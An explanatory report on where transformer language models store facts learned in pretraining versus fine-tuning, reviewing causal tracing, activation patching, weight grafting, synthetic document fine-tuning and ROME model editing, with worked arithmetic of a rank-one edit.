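# Where language models store facts learned in fine-tuning compared with facts from pretraining

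## What it means for a model to store a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and most of the facts the model can state come from there. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts, can add more. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights aren't labeled by fact, so researchers have to run experiments to find where a model stores one.

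Two facts will serve as running examples. Practically every language model learns in pretraining to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The second fact, "The capital of Andoria is Copperton", comes from *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024). Zhang, Li and Wu randomly generated names for countries and cities so that no existing model could have seen the facts before, then fine-tuned models on them. Each fact can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object: (France, capital, Paris) and (Andoria, capital, Copperton). Before fine-tuning, a model can only guess Andoria's capital. Afterwards it answers "Copperton", so something in its weights must have changed, which raises the question of whether this change resembles whatever stores "Paris".

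In a common summary, pretrained facts are stored in the MLPs of the middle layers, while fine-tuned facts are shortcuts in later layers or in attention. Testing this requires knowing roughly what those parts do and defining more precisely what it means for a fact to be stored in one of them.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a rare name like "Copperton" may take several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and many of the smaller models in this field have around 30. Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), and each part adds its output to the vector at every token position.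 *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds to it stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it.

Write hₙ for the vectors at all token positions after layer n. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the layer as two additions:

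hₙ′ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

hₙ = hₙ′ + MLPₙ(hₙ′)

Substituting each layer into the next gives

hₙ = h₀ + Σₖ [Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(hₖ′)], with k running from 1 to n.

The final vector is the original token vector plus the output of every component. The unembedding matrix then converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" should score highest. Because the vector is a sum, we can ask which component raised the score for "Paris". The contributions are rarely easy to separate, since each component's output depends on what the earlier ones added.

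Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention part has several heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head in the models discussed here computes weights for that position and each earlier one, then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their information. The vector at "France" therefore cannot depend on the later word "is", but the model has to produce the answer at "is", the last position. In a chat model, the last position is usually a formatting marker that follows the question, as Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Parameters to Answers*. Attention has to carry information from the subject position to the last position, but the architecture does not determine what that information is. In the enrichment pathway, layers would add "its capital is Paris" to the vector while they process the token "France", and attention would carry the result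 forward. In the recall pathway, attention would carry forward little more than "France", and the model would look up the capital at the last position just before the answer. A model could use both pathways.

The MLP works on each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading it as a lookup table. With bias terms left out, its output for an input vector x is

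MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Each key kᵢ and each value vᵢ is a vector of weights. The product kᵢ · x measures how well the input matches the key. In the simplest case, the function f turns negative products into zero, and the result sets how much of the value is added to the residual stream. In an idealised example, one key responds to vectors that represent France, and its value raises the score of "Paris".

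The model that Geva and colleagues studied had 4,096 key-value pairs in each of its 16 layers, and a typical input activated hundreds of pairs per layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the token that a layer's combined output ranked highest was not the one ranked highest by any single value in that layer. An MLP can therefore store a fact that is not in any single key-value pair. The term "key" also has two readings. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the per-neuron reading just given from a per-layer reading, in which the key is the whole pattern of activations f(kᵢ · x) and the second weight matrix maps that pattern to a value. Some methods of model editing, which change chosen weights directly so that the model states a different fact, rely on the per-layer reading. Many newer models compute the coefficients with an extra gating step, but the output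 is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

In the classic transformer design, MLPs hold two-thirds of the parameters in each layer, so they were an obvious place to look for facts even before there was experimental evidence that facts are stored there.

### Ways of adding a fact

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, so the weight change can occur anywhere in it. The weight change is the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's.

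Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are so thin that their product has low rank, so it can alter W only along a few directions. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. LoRA can mislead studies of where facts are stored, because the experimenter chooses which matrices receive the additions. If only the attention matrices do, the new fact will be stored in attention even if unrestricted training would have put it elsewhere.

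Continued pretraining trains a model on a new corpus, such as medical papers or computer code, using the same objective and plain-text format as pretraining. It differs from fine-tuning mostly in scale. In this report, a fact that a model first learns this way counts as fine-tuned.

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) teaches a claim through many generated documents that take the claim for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then invents document types such as news articles and textbooks, drafts documents, and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train on the mixture with LoRA. Without the web pages and a tag that marks the synthetic documents, the trained model brings up the implanted claim when asked unrelated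 questions. Anthropic also uses SDF outside experiments on invented facts, as one of the steps in aligning its Claude models.

### Three meanings of "stored"

Where a fact is stored may be a question about weights. This question is fairly clear for Copperton, because the fact must depend on some part of the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's. That difference also contains whatever else the fine-tuning taught, such as the phrasing of its sentences. The same comparison is less useful for Paris, because the only earlier weights to compare against are usually those of the untrained network, and that difference contains everything the model has learned.

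The question of where a fact is stored may instead be about the vectors a model computes while processing a prompt. The information that Andoria's capital is Copperton becomes present in these vectors at some layer and token position. This location is specific to one run on one prompt, and rewording the prompt can change it even though the weights stay the same.

The question may also be about readout, meaning which components turn the information into an answer. These components need not be specific to the fact. An attention head that retrieves the capital of whatever country the prompt mentions would work for both France and Andoria, and fine-tuning might not change it.

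The weights that store a fact, the vectors that carry it and the step that reads it out can be in different places, even in a simple case. Suppose that fine-tuning changed only an MLP in layer 8, that this MLP adds "Copperton" to the vector at "Andoria", and that an attention head in layer 20 copies it to the last position. The weights that store the fact are then in layer 8. The vectors carry it at the subject position from layer 8 and at the last position from layer 20. The readout is in the attention of layer 20. A researcher who reports "an early MLP" and one who reports "late attention" would both be right. The common summary invites this confusion, since "pretrained facts sit in middle-layer MLPs" sounds like a claim about weights, whereas "shortcuts in later layers" could easily describe readout.

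Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Patching* that a component can look decisive during a run because it collects or amplifies signals from elsewhere, even though its own weights do not contain the capability. They studied instruction following, not facts, and found candidate sources in shallow layers, attention heads in the middle layers that gathered and routed the signal, and later components that turned it into a response. Wei and colleagues distinguish between information being present in a vector and the model using it. They asked a Qwen model questions such as which continent Kenya is in, and isolated a direction in the residual stream that reflected which country the question named. That direction was already growing stronger at layers where altering it did not yet affect the model's later representation of the continent.

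### What the main methods measure

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) sets out the usual form, a logistic regression: P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x), where x is a vector from one layer and position, w is a set of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a probability. For example, one might record the last-position vectors for many true and false statements and train the probe to tell them apart. If it succeeds on statements outside its training set, the distinction can be read from the vectors at that layer and position. The probe does not show whether any later layer uses the distinction.

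Activation patching replaces a model's internal vectors to see which ones affect its answer. In the method described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), one runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its vectors, then runs it on "The capital of Italy is" while overwriting one vector with the saved version. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the vector carried something that matters to the difference between the two prompts. Repeating this at every layer and position gives a map of which vectors matter. Patching from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether a vector is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. The map covers only what differs between the prompts, so it doesn't show which parts of the model process the word "capital", which appears in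 both. Each vector also contains the contributions of all the layers before it.

Layer-wise ablation of the weight change tests the weights directly. Zhang and colleagues reset the layers of a fine-tuned model to their base-model values one after another, first from the bottom layer up and then from the top layer down. After each reset they tested the model on the new facts. If accuracy collapses, the reset has removed part of the weight change that the model needs to answer correctly. Each reset affects every token position, so the results don't distinguish a layer's effect at "Andoria" from its effect at "is".

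Weight grafting runs the other way, from the base model towards the fine-tuned one. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, choose for each component c and each token position t which model supplies the weights:

θ_c(t) = θ_c(base) if γ_c(t) = 0, and θ_c(fine-tuned) if γ_c(t) = 1

The experimenter chooses the mask γ and can, for instance, use fine-tuned weights only while the model processes the token "Andoria" and base weights everywhere else. If the model still outputs "Copperton", enrichment at the subject is sufficient. Grafting only at the last position tests recall in the same way. Patching changes the incoming residual stream, whereas grafting changes only the computation on it. Nief and colleagues' grafting differs from ablation in that it adds control over position. When the mask is the same at every position, the two methods produce identical models. For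 example, putting the fine-tuned layers 11 to 32 into the base model is the same as resetting layers 1 to 10 of the fine-tuned model to their base weights.

Ablation and grafting both require a copy of the model from before it learned the fact and a copy from after. Researchers nearly always have both copies for a fine-tuned fact but seldom for a pretrained one. As a result, much of the evidence on pretrained facts comes from patching, while some of the most direct evidence on fine-tuned facts comes from swapping weights. If the two kinds of fact seem to be stored in different places, this difference in methods may be part of the reason.

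### Why the comparison is confounded

Pretraining facts and fine-tuning facts also differ, most obviously in how often the model sees them. A model meets the capital of France an enormous number of times in pretraining, whereas Zhang and colleagues stated each Andoria-type fact in ten templates. More repetition alone does not close this gap. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating the same source text helped up to about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and performance dropped sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving up to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

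Wording is thus a second confound. Facts appear in many different wordings in pretraining data, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety may be the whole reason models learn facts well in pretraining. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning, too, varied examples of a fact make the model's knowledge of it more usable than repetition of one statement does.

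France and Andoria also differ in how much related text the model has seen. France appears in countless documents about the Seine, the Louvre and the French government, many of which never mention its capital. *Rewriting History* (2025), which altered pretraining data and retrained models on it, suggests how much such text might matter. Removing the passages in which a fact's two entities occur together made the models learn fewer facts, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Removing every mention of the entities hurt performance considerably more. Earlier training data and chains of association across documents may each explain some of the accuracy that remained after the first removal. The model has neither for Andoria, and even the name is new to it. Fine-tuning on facts about real people or places would avoid this last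 difference.

The time between training on a fact and testing it also matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work that injected fictional facts during pretraining and tracked their probabilities over time. Knowledge built up through many small updates, each of which faded unless the fact appeared again. A pretrained fact that a model still states has survived a lot of later training, whereas experimenters typically test a fine-tuned fact as soon as fine-tuning ends.

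These differences do not all go in the same direction, because fine-tuned facts vary widely in how much training text they get. The SDF models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact, which is surely more than pretraining offers for many obscure but true facts. A heavily documented SDF claim may therefore have more in common with Paris than with Copperton. Comparing Paris with Copperton changes the fact, the texts, the number of repetitions and the training stage all at once. Isolating the effect of the training stage would require inserting the same invented facts, in the same texts and with the same number of repetitions, into pretraining for one model and fine-tuning for another.

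## How facts from pretraining are stored and recalled

The usual account of how a model completes "The capital of France is" has three steps: enrichment, propagation and extraction. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) put the account in this form after experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are small by current standards. Many later studies of pretrained facts build on this account or dispute it.

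Enrichment takes place at the token "France". At first, the vector there encodes little more than which word it is. MLPs in the early and middle layers then add associations with France, which might include Europe, the Seine and Paris. In this prompt, "capital" comes before "France", so attention may already have added information about it to the vector. In "France's capital is", "capital" comes after "France", so attention can't do this, and the vector has to support any relation that might follow.

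During propagation, attention carries the relation to the last position. The vector at "is" takes in information from "capital" and comes to represent, roughly, that a capital city should come next.

The model then extracts the fact in later layers. In the prompt "The capital of France is", attention heads at "is" attend to "France" and write the matching attribute, "Paris", into the vector at that last position. MLPs at the same position can raise the score for "Paris" further.

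A subject such as "Angela Merkel" covers several tokens, which the model has to combine. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) describes earlier findings that attention in the first layers gathers information from these tokens at the last one. Most experiments on pretrained facts therefore focus on the subject's last token.

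### How researchers arrived at this account

The key-value interpretation of MLPs came first. To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each of their model's 16 layers and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the same word, while layers 10 to 16 had more keys for topics such as television shows. The researchers also checked whether each value's top-ranked token matched the token that had actually followed its key's strongest passage. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is far above chance but still low. These tests didn't examine facts specifically, but they made it plausible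 that an MLP links patterns to continuations, and a fact could be one of those links.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts directly. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, and 27,738 facts with several wordings each. A neuron here is one key-value pair, and w is its activation. Dai and colleagues scored each neuron by

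Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄)/∂w] dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. In words, they turned the neuron up gradually from zero to its normal level and added up the resulting changes in P. They then kept only the neurons that scored highly across most wordings of a fact.

Each fact had an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons". Setting their activations to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling the activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared practically none.

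The figure of four neurons per fact partly reflects the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five. Zeroing the neurons left about 70% of the answer's probability intact, so something else must also have been producing the answer. Most of the neurons were in BERT's topmost layers, but this probably doesn't contradict the findings about middle layers, because the researchers measured only at the blank, where BERT produces its answer. They also examined only MLPs, so the experiment couldn't have found a fact stored in attention.

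The middle layers enter with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In a second run they added random noise to the subject's token vectors, so that the model lost track of which building the prompt was about. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the clean run. The indirect effect of that vector is

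IE = P(answer | noise, one vector restored) − P(answer | noise)

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, the gain peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

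To test whether recall depended on the MLPs, Meng and colleagues again restored a vector at the subject, but held the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had no effect, whereas restoring one in a higher layer worked almost as well as before. Presumably the middle MLPs add the fact to the vector, so a vector restored below them still needs them, while one restored above them already contains the fact. Holding attention in its corrupted state did not produce the same difference between low and high layers.

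Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs take a representation of the subject and output its memorised properties, which attention in high layers then copies to the last token. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. Much of the common summary comes from this paper, though the paper's numbers don't fit it perfectly. The best single vector was at layer 15 of a 48-layer model, less than a third of the way up, and it restored less than half of what the noise had removed. Other researchers have disputed how much causal tracing reveals about where a fact is stored.

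Geva and colleagues (2023) studied how information reaches the last position in a query. Using about 1,200 queries per model, they prevented the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, across windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in lower layers cut it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the sentence.

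"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" examines how the vector at the last subject token gains information about the subject, a process called enrichment. It converts that vector into scores over the vocabulary and takes the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of the top 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

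The evidence on extraction is more mixed. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output to the last position ranked the model's eventual answer first for 68.2% of queries, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The answer's average rank in the subject vector was about 1,000, so attention wasn't simply copying that vector's top-ranked token. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when the researchers fed attention the subject's vectors from early layers.

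These results support the three steps as a description of most queries, but for nearly a third of queries, no attention layer ranked the answer first. The Wikipedia measure also counts words generally related to the subject, so a high score doesn't show that the vector contains the queried fact.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on what each attention head adds just before the model names the object. With five examples of each of five relations, the probes identified the right relation in Llama 3.1 8B 91.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the probes could use only what the heads had taken from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to 64.6%. This suggests that much of the information about the relation comes from other words, as the account of propagation predicts. As with any probe, though,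 the model may not use the information the probes detect. Popovič and Färber also note that recent studies find that several mechanisms, at the subject, relation and last positions, add their contributions together.

### Attention as a store

So far, attention has mainly served to move information between positions, but it also has its own weights, which can store facts. An attention head's query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices transform the information it reads from those positions. If the value and output matrices turn a vector for "France" into a vector for "Paris", the head stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and the MLPs at the subject's position only need to identify the subject as France.

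Geva and colleagues found signs in their 2023 study that attention heads store some pretrained facts. They multiplied each head's value and output matrices to get an approximate table from input tokens to output tokens. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's table listed the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The tables are approximate because they are built from raw token vectors, while heads in the middle of a model receive enriched vectors that can be very different. Still, the results suggest that some pretrained facts are stored in later-layer attention, where the common summary places fine-tuned facts.

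Theory gives no reason to expect otherwise. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start from a single matrix that stores pairs of vectors:

W = Σₛ u₍ₛ₎ eₛᵀ

Here eₛ is the vector for subject s and u₍ₛ₎ is the vector for its answer. Multiplying W by the vector for "France" returns the vector for "Paris" plus interference from the other pairs. The interference is small because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular. If each subject has its own answer, a d × d matrix can store close to d² pairs, roughly one for every parameter.

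Nichani and colleagues then considered a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP, which had to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. They proved that perfect accuracy is possible if the number of either attention parameters or MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The transformer architecture therefore does not require facts to be stored in MLPs.

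Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, removed the MLP altogether and asked how much a single attention layer can memorise. The facts were triples such as (Astrid, born_in, Singapore). For a subject s and relation r, the layer's score for an object o is

score(o) = E(r, o) + Σₕ [aₕ(s) Vₕ(s, o) + aₕ(r) Vₕ(r, o)]

E is the direct contribution of the relation token, aₕ is head h's attention to each token, and Vₕ is the head's table mapping tokens to objects. Suppose that "France" raises the scores of Paris, Lyon and Marseille, while "capital" raises those of Paris, Rome and Berlin. Paris then scores highest because both words raise its score, although no single table entry contains the whole triple.

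Wong roughly estimates a layer's capacity as the number of dimensions in its token vectors plus the number of heads times the width of their value-output matrices. Wong measures the size of a set of facts by its rank, which counts independent patterns, so facts with shared structure count as fewer. Wong tested 3,947 pairings of small layers with random sets of up to 200 triples. When correct answers had to have at least 95% probability, layers could memorise sets whose estimated rank was one to two times their estimated capacity. Widening the value-output matrices helped more than widening the query-key matrices, which fits the idea that the value-output matrices store the facts. The vectors in these layers had at most six dimensions, so the experiment shows that such layers can memorise facts but gives little evidence about how large models use this ability.

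Parameter counts give a rough idea of where a large model stores facts. In the classic transformer design, attention's value and output matrices together have a quarter as many parameters as the MLP. If capacity were the only consideration, MLPs would hold about four times as many facts as attention.

### How far the middle-layer MLP summary holds

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a theoretical paper, still cites the work on locating and editing facts as strong evidence that MLPs store facts. Hochman and colleagues, writing at about the same time, call the idea that specific MLP layers store facts a simplistic "folk view". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because MLPs can be the main store of facts without any particular layer holding a particular fact.

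*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pattern found in GPT models holds in other families by repeating causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had a large effect.

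Choe and colleagues then restored a vector while holding either attention or the MLPs in their corrupted state at the layers where each had seemed most important. The table shows the share of the restoration effect that disappeared.

| Model | Attention blocked | MLP blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

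On this test, MLPs are essential and attention is nearly dispensable in Qwen, as in the other models. Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the blocked attention layers, so they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen, the early attention layers were again important. They conclude that Qwen models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention layers.

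That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If early attention assembles "Angela" and "Merkel" into one subject, removing that attention will damage recall even when every fact about Merkel is in the MLPs. The last experiment also counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject, which is a looser test than whether the model gave the right answer. The split also doesn't follow model families neatly, since Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in this experiment while Llama 3.1 8B depended on early MLPs.

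Two studies use different labels for the important layers in Qwen2.5-7B. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) reports causal tracing on the model with 1,000 prompts and finds strong MLP effects in the middle layers at the last subject token, along with an important role for attention. Choe and colleagues also included this model, but they describe the important layers as early.

Hochman and colleagues measured how early a model can stop processing a fact's subject and still answer correctly. For 2,000 facts per model, they froze the subject's vector at some layer and passed it unchanged to all later layers. On average, Llama 3.1 8B could still answer correctly with the vector frozen after layer 4.6 of 32, and Qwen3 8B after layer 8.0 of 36. Some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or 20.

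They next searched for the smallest set of layers the model needed to recall a fact. They passed the subject through only a chosen subset of layers and, at the skipped layers, used vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. Counting the initial token vector as a step, the sets averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. A third of the sets in Llama and nearly four-fifths of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. Most facts also had an alternative set deeper in the model. In some cases a broad relation such as continent needed fewer layers than a specific one such as headquarters, but the order of the relations differed between the two models.

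For 44.5% of facts in Llama, the final vector from this process was not enough to recover the answer, and later tokens also needed vectors from intermediate steps. So a fact can depend on several layers even when one vector looks decisive on average.

The freezing point shows only that the model needs no further computation at the subject's position. Hochman and colleagues take it as the layer by which the answer is available in the subject's vector, but by then the vector might contain either "Paris" or a representation of France clear enough for attention heads and MLPs at the last position to supply "Paris" from their own weights. Given the head tables found in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the second seems a real possibility for at least some facts.

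The claim that pretrained facts are stored in middle-layer MLPs has held up better for the MLPs than for the middle layers. Choe and colleagues found that blocking early MLPs at the subject seriously impaired recall in every model family they tested. The layers involved are often in the first third of the model, and each fact tends to need several of them. Attention probably also stores some of what the model recalls.

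### Whether later training moves pretrained facts

A fine-tuned model stores both the fact about Paris from pretraining and the fact about Copperton from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning also changed where the Paris fact is stored, studies of the base model would be a poor guide to its location in the fine-tuned model.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they used the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the finished instruct model. The prompts asked whether a statement was true. They ran each model on a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the vector at one layer and token with its counterpart from "The city of Paris is in France".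 They measured how far this moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", repeated it for every layer and token, and averaged the results into a map.

Post-training barely changed the maps. Across seven datasets of 25 to 487 statement pairs, the correlation between the base Llama model's map and those of its two post-trained versions ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. The Mistral models gave similar results. In all the models, the influential vectors were at the subject, the object and the last token.

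Du and colleagues also patched vectors between the base model and the post-trained model. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, so post-training had kept the old representations usable. Patching in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training had added something the base model couldn't use.

The correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides differences among weaker effects. Single cells still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging would also hide individual facts that moved in different directions. In addition, the task was to judge a statement that already contained the object, such as "Paris", which may not use the same components as producing the object. Even so, the result makes it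 unlikely that ordinary post-training moves pretrained facts on a large scale.

Du and colleagues extracted one of the seven datasets, a set of 55 statement pairs, from the data used for supervised fine-tuning. On these pairs, the map for the fine-tuned Llama model again matched the base model's, with a correlation of 0.997. But the base model may well have learned many of these facts in pretraining. None of the datasets contained invented facts like Andoria's capital, which the base model could not have known.

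## What patching and editing reveal about location

If changing one matrix in one MLP makes a model complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon", that does not show that the matrix used to hold "Paris". After their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and applied it at every layer and at various token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits carried over to other wordings best when they targeted the last subject token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Tracing had pointed to roughly the same region. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts, but the algebra behind the edit gives a reason to doubt that conclusion.

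### The arithmetic of an edit

ROME treats each MLP layer as a map from keys to values. The key k is the whole pattern of activations inside the MLP at the last subject token, and the value is the MLP's output Wk, where W is the second weight matrix. An edit replaces W with a new matrix W′ that satisfies W′k = v*, where v* is the chosen new output. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and the simplest choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the entries of W.

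Write W′ = W + D. Then D has to satisfy Dk = v* − Wk, which fixes the product of each row of D with k. The shortest row with a given product points along k, because any part at right angles to k would add length without affecting the product. Each row of D is therefore k times the matching entry of v* − Wk, divided by the squared length of k. Stacking the rows gives

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

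The added matrix has rank one, since all its rows are multiples of the same vector.

In a small example, k = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, Wk = (1, 0) stands for "Paris", and v* = (0, 1) stands for "Lyon". The difference v* − Wk is (−1, 1), so the rows of D are (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying D by k gives (−1, 1), so the edit changes the output to (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1), the vector for "Lyon".

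The edit also changes the output for other subjects. For a subject with key q, the change is (v* − Wk)(kᵀq) / (kᵀk), which depends on how closely q lines up with k.

| Key | kᵀq | Change in output | Share of the full change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 100% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | (−0.96, 0.96) | 96% |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0% |

If (0.8, 0.6) happens to be the key for Belgium, the edit pushes Belgium's capital towards Lyon almost as hard as it pushes France's.

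ROME limits this kind of damage with a covariance term. Meng and colleagues collected keys from a sample of Wikipedia text as the columns of a matrix K, computed C = KKᵀ, and used

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, this reduces to the simple formula. Otherwise, C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which keys are often large, so the edit depends more on what is unusual about the subject. Suppose that in the example C has 25 in both diagonal entries and 24 in the other two. The keys for France and Belgium then share a very common direction, (1, 1), which the formula mostly ignores. The dot product of C⁻¹k and Belgium's key, (0.8, 0.6), is zero, so the edit doesn't affect Belgium. The output for the key (0.8, −0.6) now changes by more than three times the intended amount in the opposite direction, but keys like that should be rare with this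 C.

To obtain k, Meng and colleagues averaged the subject's activations over 50 short random openings. To find v*, they searched for an output vector that made the model give the new answer while leaving its predictions after "[subject] is a" mostly unchanged. None of these steps depends on whether the MLP supplied the old answer. Even if Wk has nothing to do with capitals, adding v* − Wk changes the MLP's output to v*. The same method works at any layer whose output can affect the answer, provided v* is strong enough to outweigh the other layers' contributions.

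Because the researcher changed only one matrix, a successful edit shows where the model stores "Lyon", but not where it stored "Paris" before the edit.

### Tracing as a guide to editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and traced each by restoring five adjacent MLPs at a time. They then edited each fact separately at nine different layers, replacing the true object with a false one, and scored each edit by

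rewrite score = (P′ − P) / (1 − P)

where P and P′ are the probabilities of the false object before and after the edit. A score of 1 means the edited model is certain of the new answer.

ROME and a related method usually edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9. Tracing placed many of the facts outside this range, some as late as layers 16 to 20, but the edits still worked. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The exception makes sense because no attention follows the last MLP to carry its output from the subject to the position where the model answers.

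At most layers, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was close to zero. At layer 6 it was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there. Tracing alone explained 1.6% of the variance in rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding tracing raised that only to 94.8%.

These percentages probably exaggerate how much the choice of layer matters. Nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, so most of the variance presumably came from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But tracing also did poorly when Hase and colleagues used a harder measure, testing ROME's edits on paraphrased prompts. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance on that measure, and tracing added only 2.4 points.

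They also varied the task and the editing method. They tried to erase a fact, strengthen it, or force the correct answer when noise obscured the subject, instead of inserting a false answer. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in rewrite scores than the choice of layer alone. The largest gain came from the noisy-subject task, which most closely resembles causal tracing.

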